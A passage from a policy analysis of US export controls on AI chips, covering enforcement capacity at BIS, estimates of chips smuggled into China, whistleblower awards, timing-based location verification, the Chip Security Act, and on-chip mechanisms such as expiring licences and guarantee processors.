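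The unit's annual budget is about 5% of what the buyer in the $2.5 billion case spent on servers. It also polices exports of many other products with military uses, so only some of the 299 people work on chips. More money might not readily improve enforcement, because GAO, Congress's auditor, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted a bureau-wide one in 2016.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). By Peters' account, enforcement cost $87 million in the 2025 financial year and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But the largest recent civil penalties, $252 million from Applied Materials and $95 million from Cadence, concerned chipmaking machines and design software. Unlike those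 companies, a chip smuggler's shell company may have almost nothing to pay a fine with. Fines are also a poor measure of safety, because an agency that prevented every violation would collect none.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases. It estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

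Epoch AI's newer estimate covers everything up to the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two calculations:

- **Chips that left legal channels.** Epoch AI added up indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then allowed for false allegations, for chips that never reached China and for undetected smuggling. Its median guess is that about 25% of diversion comes to light, partly by analogy with tax evasion. The result is about 530,000.
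- **Chips on sale in China.** Reselling these chips is legal there, so journalists can find vendors and ask about their orders. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000). It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The result is about 700,000.

The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because each range spans about a factor of ten. Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged diversion: the $2.5 billion one and that of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Neither has led to a conviction, and prosecutors haven't charged Megaspeed. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk projected a similar total of 452,000, but started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's vendor calculation also partly relies on CNAS.

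Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the roughly $18,000 per H100-equivalent implied by the largest case, the $3.2 billion difference would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents shipped through Malaysia alone. That makes the low end of Epoch AI's range look too low, unless much of the difference has a cause other than smuggling.

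Prosecutors have brought some large smuggling cases. A Texas man and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. A year later the FBI arrested the owner of a Californian company. The Justice Department accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

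These cases came late. In the $2.5 billion case, servers worth at least $510 million allegedly reached China over a few weeks in April and May 2025, but the indictment came only in March 2026. Epoch AI attributes 141,000 H100-equivalents to the whole scheme. At 40% of peak speed, that much computing power could have completed a training run of Grok 4's size in about three and a half months.

### What sellers can and can't check

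The failed Thai order shows that a seller's own checks can work, but the Megaspeed case shows their limits. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inspections accounted for only about 86,000. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspectors got the impression that the company didn't want them to look in some of the boxes. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged that smuggling occurs but still believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

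Chip deliveries may have continued after sales stopped. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months, directly or through third parties. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship.

A chipmaker knows more about its customers than any inspector, but it loses a sale whenever it acts on a suspicion, so its records may be more useful than its judgement. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 but asked Nvidia for its sales records only in May 2025. If chipmakers had to send BIS their inspection results routinely, officials could see a shortfall of thousands of chips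 without waiting for the seller to interpret it.

### The value of one more investigator

The proposed expansion costs $179 million for 370 positions, or about $484,000 each. How many chips one position keeps out of China depends on several guesses:

- US authorities have charged people in six chip-smuggling investigations since January 2025, or about three a year. If half of BIS's enforcement staff work on chips, each case takes about 50 years of one person's work.
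- Each case prevents $300 million of smuggling, the size of the recent Californian one. That is about 17,000 H100-equivalents.
- Other smugglers replace half of those chips.

On these assumptions, one more investigator keeps about 170 H100-equivalents a year out of China at just under $3,000 each, about a sixth of their purchase price. If a typical case prevented only $30 million of smuggling, the cost would be nearly $30,000 each, more than the chips' purchase price.

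The calculation uses the average output of existing staff, and new staff usually achieve less. But Kessler says investigators already have more leads than they can handle, so returns may not fall quickly. The calculation also leaves out deterrence, which could be the larger effect.

Large smuggling cases matter out of proportion to the number of chips involved. Vendors in China have described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips and one order of 2,000. A developer with 2,000 H100s would need about 20 years to train a model of Grok 4's size. Breaking up many small rings would therefore do little to prevent frontier training, unless someone was pooling the rings' chips.

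### Paying insiders

Handling thousands of fake servers takes warehouse workers, drivers and clerks, any of whom could report the scheme. The proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give 10–30% of a collected fine to the person whose original information led to it. The bill would require BIS to open a secure reporting channel within 120 days and investigate credible reports within 60 days, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Awards would apply only to collected fines above $1 million, and foreigners could receive them, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

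A whistleblower whose tip led to a fine as large as Applied Materials' would receive between $25 million and $76 million. That gives employees of large server makers a strong reason to report smuggling, but a warehouse worker in Malaysia may not have the same incentive, because there is no award if the employer is a shell company that never pays its fine. Awarding a share of the value of confiscated chips and money as well would help to give such workers a reason to report, if the final terms don't already allow it.

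If tips led to two more large cases a year, and inside information cut the work on each from 50 person-years to 20, the programme would cost about $24 million a year, including ten people to handle reports. It would keep out about 17,000 H100-equivalents a year, at roughly $1,400 each. The estimate excludes the awards because they come from fines that the government wouldn't otherwise have collected. The programme comes out about twice as cost-effective as hiring investigators, but that difference is too small to trust. The stronger argument for awards is that the government pays them only when a tip leads to a fine.

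Awards are still no substitute for staff. If investigators have too many leads already, more tips will mostly lengthen the queue.

The Senate passed an amended version of the bill on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to CongressDocket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, but it isn't law. In June, Kean's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding the text to the defence bill. Eastland's December report names three chip bills that leaders have approved for the defence package, and this isn't one of them. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

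### Whether fewer chips make AI safer

The analysis so far depends on the assumption that keeping chips out of China reduces severe harm. This assumption is the most disputed step in the case for export controls, and better enforcement can't show whether it is true.

The controls have coincided with a very large gap in compute between China and the rest of the world. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is about a third of China's total and 3% of the world's. This implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 9% of the world's 22 million. Broadcom shipped as much compute for Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that H100-equivalents ignore memory and software, so the real gap may be larger.

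China's own factories can't close this gap soon. SMIC has only 5% of the world's contract chipmaking, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory probably limits how many AI chips Chinese companies can finish. A reasonable guess is that they will make the equivalent of a few hundred thousand H100s in 2026, and that output will grow much faster in 2027 and 2028 as Chinese memory production expands. The Match Act, also approved for the defence package, would slow this growth by restricting sales of chipmaking machines.

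The safety argument for denying access to chips is that fewer organisations can then train the most dangerous models, and those in the lead can be more careful. This benefit is easy to exaggerate. Epoch AI estimates that world production of AI compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. If China's compute grew at that rate, losing the third that is smuggled would set it back by a little over five months. That could be enough time to test a model properly or fix a serious flaw, but the leading developers may use it to train the next model instead.

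Denying chips to China also mostly redirects them rather than reducing the total. IFP examines whether making H200s for China would leave fewer chips for American customers, since factories can make only so many. When supply is that limited, a chip that China can't buy goes to someone else, often an American developer. The world then has as much frontier training as before, but more of it happens in one country. This is safer only if that country's developers are more careful or easier to regulate.

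Critics also argue that the controls speed up the race. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, and their money pays for better Huawei chips. No American licence, customer check or location tracker would apply to a chip designed and made in China, so Western governments could lose their influence later by denying chips now. The game-theoretic model that Ansari describes also supports this argument.

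This objection would be stronger if China wanted to remain dependent on American chips. When the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, China responded by restricting imports of the chip. Years of American controls may have led China to do this, but relaxing them now probably wouldn't change its policy. China is also unlikely to fill its data centres with chips that another government could monitor or limit.

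The effect of export controls on cooperation with China is harder to judge. An agreement to limit dangerous training runs would need China's consent, and the controls give China a grievance as well as something to bargain for. They haven't stopped the two governments from talking, as Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day the remote-access rule took effect.

On balance, denying access to chips probably reduces risk for a few years, mainly by limiting how many developers can reach the frontier. The benefit shrinks as China produces more chips, and the controls could increase risk overall if they prevented an agreement.

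### The safety return on licences and enforcement

The estimates below are for barred actors, with R and p equal to 1. In these estimates, new risks (N) cancel half of each benefit because of the objections to denial.

| | Licences for chips to China | 370 more enforcement staff | Whistleblower awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk that depends on this compute (S) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of that compute kept out (C × D × A) | 0.44 | 0.065 | 0.035 |
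| Benefit before new risks | 0.22 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Benefit after new risks | 0.11 | 0.0065 | 0.0035 |
| Yearly cost | $1.4 billion | $90 million | $24 million |
| Benefit per $10 million | 0.0008 | 0.0007 | 0.0015 |

For licences, C is 0.9, and D and A are both 0.7. D accounts for smuggling, and A accounts for BIS approvals. The figures for staff and awards are shares of the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2025. Only half of the new staff would work on chips, so the table includes half of their cost.

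Most of the cost of licences comes from lost sales. IFP estimates that the January rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. If each chip sold for $25,000, half of it profit, and the makers found other buyers for all but a tenth of them, they would lose $1.25 billion in profit. If they found no other buyers, they would lose $12.5 billion, and the return would fall to about a tenth of the figure in the table.

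The three returns are too close to rank. The remote-access rule can't be ranked against them either, because the same objections apply to it and would cut its return from 0.0024 to about 0.0012. Someone who thinks that denial does more harm than good should reject all four measures and expect better investigators to increase the harm.

For anyone who accepts the policy of denying access to chips, better inspections look like the best use of additional money. If testing a random sample of servers cost $1 million a year and prevented 1% of smuggling, its return would be 0.01 per $10 million after accounting for new risks, more than ten times the return on extra staff.

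## Verifying where chips are

Inspectors can visit only a small share of the sites where American chips should be, and export documents do not reliably show whether the chips are at the others. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said smuggled chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Location verification means getting technical evidence that a chip is in or near its authorised location. It would let officials check a chip directly, without tracing every sale.

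### Timing a signed reply

The leading method measures how quickly a chip answers a message. A trusted server at a known place, which engineers call a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it, and a processor in the same machine sends the result back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

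**Distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, but an official suspects they are in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. Light in a vacuum travels 300 km per millisecond, so a signal from Singapore needs at least 17.3 milliseconds for the 5,200 km round trip to Shenzhen. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in under 17 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, provided its key is still secret. To rule out the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 km away, the reply must arrive within about 13 milliseconds. A chip in Singapore could usually answer in a millisecond or two.

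Signals in optical fibre travel more slowly, at about 200 km per millisecond. If officials assume that the message went through fibre, any reply in under 26 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes this assumption in an example with real internet timings. A message from a landmark in Osaka takes about 9.3 milliseconds to reach a data centre in Tokyo and return, so a chip that replies in that time must be within 933 km of the landmark and can't be in China. The round trip to a data centre in Shanghai takes about 48.5 milliseconds, which only places the chip within 4,848 km, so it could be in Japan or China.

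It is safer to assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, but the test then rejects more chips whose owners report their locations truthfully. The limit for the Tokyo chip would rise to 1,400 km, slightly more than the distance from Osaka to Shanghai, so the chip would fail even though it is only about 400 km from Osaka. Brass and Aarne expect such failures to be common, perhaps in more than half of checks where the owner is truthful. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem in this case.

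A fast reply can confirm that a chip is close to a landmark, but a slow one doesn't show that the chip is in China. Internet traffic often takes detours, and an owner can add delay deliberately. Officials therefore have to treat any chip that doesn't reply quickly as unverified and find out why.

### Why not use satellites?

Satellite positioning can be accurate to about 3 metres, but it depends on radio signals that are easy to fake. Brass and Aarne cite researchers who spent about $200 building equipment to fake GPS signals, and others who steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting the change. The signals may also fail to reach chips inside a data centre.

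An unsigned implementation plan, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests using authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo satellites as an additional check near borders. Owners would need to install antennas, so the check is more practical for a few sensitive sites than for every data centre.

Adding landmarks is usually a better way to improve accuracy. Each landmark places the chip inside a circle, so with several landmarks the chip must be where the circles overlap. A method with many landmarks can also tolerate a few that give false readings. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) describes such a method, which located devices to within 100 km over much of the area tested.

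Accuracy of 100 km is more than enough to tell Singapore from China, but it can be too coarse near a border. Gdańsk in Poland, for example, is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests supporting location estimates near such borders with other evidence from the network.

### Tests on real chips

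Researchers have demonstrated a basic version on Nvidia H100s. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the landmarks ran on Google's existing cloud service, so a full system might not need its own buildings or machines. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) also describes the prototype as successful. Neither reports how accurately it located the chips, so the demonstration is evidence that H100s can take part in such checks, but not that they can be located precisely.

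*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports accuracy figures for other data-centre chips. Alpay and Alpay rented an Nvidia B200 and timed messages to it from 169 measurement devices around the world. They placed it within 44 km of its claimed data centre and rejected all 11 false locations they tried. For an older V100, which was farther from the nearest measurement device, the error was up to 270 km, but they still rejected every false location.

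A test with fewer and more distant landmarks went much worse. For a rented machine in Sofia, timings from 30 landmarks ruled out places such as Tokyo and New York but not Reykjavik, about 3,700 km away. Because accuracy depends heavily on the number and position of the landmarks, a law that required timing checks but let companies choose the landmarks could achieve very little.

In the B200 test, one measuring device gave a physically impossible result because its registered location was wrong. Alpay and Alpay could discard that result because 168 other devices agreed on a location. Officials would need to verify the positions of their measuring devices before using the results against anyone.

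These tests used rented chips whose owners had no obvious reason to cheat. A smuggler might distort the timings, take over a landmark or steal a chip's key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access may be able to extract the key, and propose identifying chips by tiny physical differences instead. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips in small tests, but a national system would have to distinguish millions.

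Brass and Aarne think location checks based on timing would deter most companies but not reliably stop a determined state. They recommend a central registry of where each chip should be, because an attacker would then have to imitate a particular location, not just hide the true one.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built location verification into software that its customers install to monitor their chips. In December 2025, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* reported that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to publish the code so that outside researchers could examine it.

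Nvidia's location verification feature was due to work first on its Blackwell chips. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, Blackwell chips have better security for attestation, in which a device cryptographically signs a statement about its identity or the software it is running. Nvidia was still examining options for older chips, including the H100's generation.

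On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's hearing, Nvidia said that neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. IANS reports that BIS will be able to use the software in audits to check which chips a company has and where they are. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* says Nvidia will also inspect chips after delivery but hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers that don't comply.

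Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, a very small share of those sold. Even if each counted as 2.5 H100-equivalents, they would total 250,000, or about 1% of the roughly 22 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. If Nvidia supplied two thirds of that compute, the software covers less than 2% of Nvidia's share.

That share is also unlikely to include many smuggled chips, because companies with nothing to hide are the most willing to install tracking software. The new requirement should help, since it also covers neoclouds that would not have volunteered. But it may not cover a shell company that buys servers through a reseller and never opens a data centre.

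Better data could also change Nvidia's legal position. Avellar and Grunewald explain that chip designers and server makers generally aren't liable for what later buyers do unless they know that a buyer intends to divert the chips. Warning signs create a duty to investigate, and a seller can't avoid this duty by refusing to look. Once Nvidia can see that thousands of a customer's chips have never connected, it will find it harder to claim ignorance when that customer orders more. This gives Nvidia a reason to act on the data but also to limit how much it collects, so BIS should receive the results directly.

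### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would legally require this kind of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and eight House members introduced their own version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips. Under the text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, the requirement applies before a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would miss chips already abroad unless someone moved them again.

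Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with their chips. MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips* adds that the Commerce and Defense Departments would study further security mechanisms and could require them later. Commerce would recommend ways to make export controls more flexible, which could give foreign buyers something in return for accepting the checks.

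The bill doesn't require any mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to a clause quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. A geofence would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The clause makes the bill easier for foreign customers to accept but less effective, because a smuggled chip would keep working after officials located it.

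The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, unanimously according to Avellar and Grunewald. By December its description had broadened. Eastland writes that the Commerce Department would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner says the definition includes physical checks. An exporter might therefore comply by counting chips periodically, without measuring any delays.

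On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence package. The Act wasn't yet law on 5 December, but Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century. If the president signs the package by the end of December and the final text keeps the 180-day deadline, the Commerce Department will have until about the end of June 2027 to meet it.

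### The dispute over tracking

Chip companies first argued that tracking was impractical. In July 2025 two industry groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, asked Congress to study its feasibility before passing a law. Critics also said that 180 days was too short, because major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replied that the necessary keys were already inside Nvidia's chips. A software rollout could take as little as six months, according to an IAPS estimate cited by Transformer. Nvidia now requires some customers to use such a system, so it is hard to argue that tracking its newest chips is infeasible. Older chips and those of smaller designers may still need more time.

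The more serious objection is that attackers could exploit the tracking software. Signing a random number doesn't require access to a customer's data, but even simple software can have flaws if it is badly written. Keeping the location software small and separate from other software would reduce this danger. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the condition and inventory of a customer's chips, and a thief who broke into those records could learn where thousands of valuable chips are.

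False alarms are likely because internet routes can be very indirect. Brass and Aarne found that messages between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long as messages between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times farther away. The unsigned plan recommends taking about 20 measurements at a time, using only the fastest, and flagging a chip only if slow responses persist for hours or days. This prevents false alarms from brief congestion but not from permanently indirect routes, which require a closer landmark.

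False alarms may still be manageable, because chips in the same building usually share an internet connection. If exported chips were in 1,000 data centres and 2% of those had persistent routing problems, officials would have 20 sites to investigate rather than a separate case for every chip.

Timing checks don't work while a chip is in a warehouse or on a ship, and Transformer reports that smugglers usually divert chips in transit. A registry could partly solve this by setting a date by which each chip should connect. In the $2.5 billion smuggling case, a three-month deadline could have alerted officials to missing servers by about August 2025, roughly seven months before the indictment. But honest buyers sometimes store chips while they wait for power or buildings, so officials should ask why a chip hasn't connected before they penalize the buyer.

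Officials can also use methods that don't depend on a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald compare timing with five alternatives:

| Method | Their effectiveness rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Smugglers can forge documents |
| Visiting the site | High | Visits are expensive, and replicas can fool inspectors |
| Watching through installed cameras | Medium | AI can generate false video |
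| Directing staff through the site by video | Medium | AI can generate false video, though unexpected requests make this harder |
| Asking for randomly chosen chips back | High | Embassies need secure storage and trained staff |
| Timing signed replies | High | It can't see chips in transit or storage |

They suggest using timing to monitor chips continuously and sending inspectors where the results look odd. Random returns seem especially useful for chips in storage. An owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby American embassy or other official site, which would be difficult if the chip was already in China. If a company had diverted half of its chips, five random requests would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of them.

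Random returns would probably cause little disruption. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, a company with 2,000 chips would expect to replace about nine a year anyway.

Foreign customers may dislike American tracking even if it is secure and accurate, and some could turn to Chinese suppliers. Brass and Aarne argue that tracking could help trade, because a government that can verify individual chips has less need to restrict whole countries. To persuade customers, the United States would have to relax some restrictions in return, for example by approving orders faster for companies that accept the checks. So far it has promised buyers little. Even so, most customers would probably accept tracking for the next few years, while Chinese chips remain scarce.

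China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown functions in the H20, according to TechInformed. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. Chinese distrust would help against smuggling, because buyers might pay less for a chip that could reveal its location. But tracking could also give Beijing another reason to favour Huawei over the chips that the United States wants to sell to China.

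### The cost per chip and the safety return

The timing system itself is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The landmark figure assumes 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer. Brass and Aarne had estimated that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million, because they expected to need only a few dozen landmarks at a much lower price. The higher estimate is safer to use, because a sparse network performed badly in the Sofia test.

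Compliance would probably cost more than the technology. If 500 foreign operators each spend $50,000 a year on compliance and the government hires 20 officials at $240,000 each, the total for the first year is about $43 million, including the firmware and the upper figure for landmarks. If exporters ship 2 million covered chips that year, this is about $22 per chip, less than 0.1% of a $25,000 purchase price.

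The table gives rough judgements for barred actors, with R equal to 1. The first column assumes that officials only investigate suspicious results. The second assumes that BIS also blocks further deliveries to a buyer until the buyer's earlier chips have responded to location checks, which adds $20 million in costs from delays to honest customers.

| | Investigation only | Further deliveries also depend on replies |
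|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk that depends on smuggled compute (S) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Coverage (C) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of preventing or noticing a violation in time (D) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that someone then stops the harm (A) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Chance that the system is ready in time (p) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Benefit before new risks | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| Benefit after new risks | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Yearly cost | $43 million | $63 million |
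| Benefit per $10 million | 0.0019 | 0.0026 |

As with the other measures against smuggling, new risks cancel half the benefit. C is 0.6 because the rule wouldn't cover many older chips. A is low in the first column because BIS already has more leads than it can follow, and officials can't recover or switch off a chip in China. Blocking the next delivery is quicker than a prosecution and would have mattered in the Megaspeed case.

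Both returns are close to those for whistleblower awards and the remote-access rule, so the estimates don't show which measure is best. The largest uncertainty is lost sales. If distrust reduced the 2 million sales by 1%, American companies would lose $250 million in profit, at $12,500 per chip, and the return in the first column would fall to about 0.0003. If they found other buyers for nine tenths of those chips, the return would be about 0.0012.

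The estimate includes no reduction in risks from anyone who keeps chips where they are allowed to be. A Chinese company renting chips that are allowed to be in Malaysia would pass every location check, and so would an American developer training a dangerous model in Indiana.

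## Limits built into chips

Location checks can show that a chip is probably in the wrong country, but they don't stop it from working there. A limit built into the chip could make it less useful or disable it, even if nobody found the chip. Such a limit could also restrain an owner who bought chips legally and then broke the rules. Engineers have proposed four main designs. The simplest restricts how chips connect to each other, and the most ambitious adds a separate processor that enforces rules agreed between governments.

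### Limits on links between chips

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. In 2024, researchers at RAND led by Gabriel Kulp proposed selling chips in "fixed sets". Chips could exchange data at full speed within their set but only slowly with chips outside it, so a smuggler with a hundred sets couldn't combine them into one training cluster.

One way to build this is with encryption. Each chip stores a list of the chips it may work with. Before it sends data over a fast link, it encrypts the data so that only those chips can read it. If the owner connects an unlisted chip, that chip can't read the data it receives, so it can't join the computation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that encrypting an H100's fastest links would take roughly 3% of its computing power, and encrypting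 its connection to the wider network would take roughly 0.5%.

A set of 256 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need about three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and 31 years to reach 10²⁶. If each set had an outside connection of one gigabyte per second, sending one update for every weight of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take 13.5 minutes, while a large cluster normally finishes a whole training step in seconds.

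Like BIS's remote-access limit, fixed sets do little to prevent harms that need less compute. The same 256 chips could train a biological model with 10²³ FLOP in 11 days. The design also depends on training needing fast links, which is becoming less true. In reinforcement learning, separate sets can generate attempts independently and exchange mostly text, with occasional new weights.

Chipmakers may have a commercial reason to build link limits anyway. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that some customers breach Nvidia's terms by connecting large numbers of its gaming chips to train AI. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would add another incentive by extending export controls only for chips without such security features.

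### Licences that run out

An offline licence is a small signed file that allows a fixed amount of use on one chip. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) describes a version that needs only new firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. Each licence contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's work. A regulator signs the file with a secret key. The owner can deliver it by any route, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

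When the chip starts, it checks that the licence carries the chip's identity number and the regulator's signature, that the allowance is plausible, and that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before. It then counts down the allowance as it works. If a check fails or the count reaches zero, the chip stops computing until it gets a valid licence.

Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which an H100 would use up in about six days. A training run of Grok 4's size on 100,000 H100s would take nearly five months, so the regulator would have about 25 chances to stop it.

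The chip needs regular permission because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building. But an owner with a stock of unused licences could keep running the chip after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. To prevent this, the regulator could grant more licences only after receiving signed evidence that the chip had used its old ones.

Public documents suggest that the H100 already has the most important security features, including checks that reject altered or outdated firmware. It is less clear how much protected memory is free to record used licences. If a chip had 100 spare bits and each licence permanently used one, each licence would have to last at least 18 days to cover a five-year working life. A chip with no spare memory could instead send the regulator a random number each time it started and wait for a signed reply.

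Petrie thought a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. Persuading the chipmaker is probably harder. Only the chipmaker can sign new firmware, and it has little reason to write software that stops its own products from working.

These licences also don't show what a chip is used for. A chip uses up clock cycles at the same rate whether it is forecasting the weather or training a model to design weapons, so the regulator has to rely on what it knows about the owner when deciding whether to license the chip.

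### Counting operations

A meter that counts operations comes closer to legal thresholds, which are set in FLOP. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips. These would be the cheapest basis for a meter but also the weakest, because engineers designed them to find faults and firmware can access them.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a sturdier design with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right. The block has an allowance of operations that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises with each valid licence and falls by one with each operation. Whenever the allowance is zero, the block stops its part of the chip, which spoils the whole computation. To use the chip without a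 licence, someone would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

The blocks would take up very little space. The circuit that checks a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates and accounts for most of a block's 40,000 transistors:

**10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors**

**400 million ÷ 80 billion transistors in an H100 = 0.5%**

Manufacturing costs should therefore rise very little, although designing and testing the blocks would cost more. Licensing would also become a larger operation, because each block generates its own random number and needs its own signed reply, twice a day in Petrie's example. A million chips would need 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second, unless one signature could cover many blocks.

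A training run can use thousands of chips, so one chip's count of operations doesn't show how large the run is. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to add up the counts without counting any operation twice. Each chip keeps a log of the operations behind its data, listed by chip, and attaches the log to any data it sends. Suppose chip X does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip Y, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips kept only a running total, X would add Y's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Because the log lists each chip's operations separately, X can tell that its own 2,000 are already included and get the correct total of 3,000. The log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes.

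A developer might try to hide earlier training by loading a half-trained model as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, the system could reject large files unless an auditor had inspected them or recorded their digital fingerprints months before. If each run were capped at 10²⁶ FLOP and its result could not be reused for three months, a developer would need about two and a half years to reach a total of 10²⁷ FLOP.

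### A separate processor in a sealed case

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It puts the AI chip in a protective case with a guarantee processor, a small computer that checks whether the chip's work follows a set of rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor. The rules are software, so governments could change them without replacing the hardware. One rule might cap total training compute, and another might require a safety test before a large run could continue.

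If the guarantee processor only verifies compliance, a chip that breaks a rule keeps running, but its owner doesn't get the signed certificate that proves the rules were followed. If the processor also enforces the rules, it blocks the computation. The certificate can state only that a model took less than a certain amount of compute, which might let rival states check that an agreement is being kept without revealing their methods. Opening the case triggers a separate mechanism that erases the secret keys and can destroy the chip.

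The guarantee processor can be much weaker than the chip it checks. A Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, and Petrie and Aarne suggest a processor that can redo the work of one of them, using about 0.5% of the chip's power. Even occasional checks would catch widespread cheating. If a developer falsely described 1% of its operations, 500 random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one false description.

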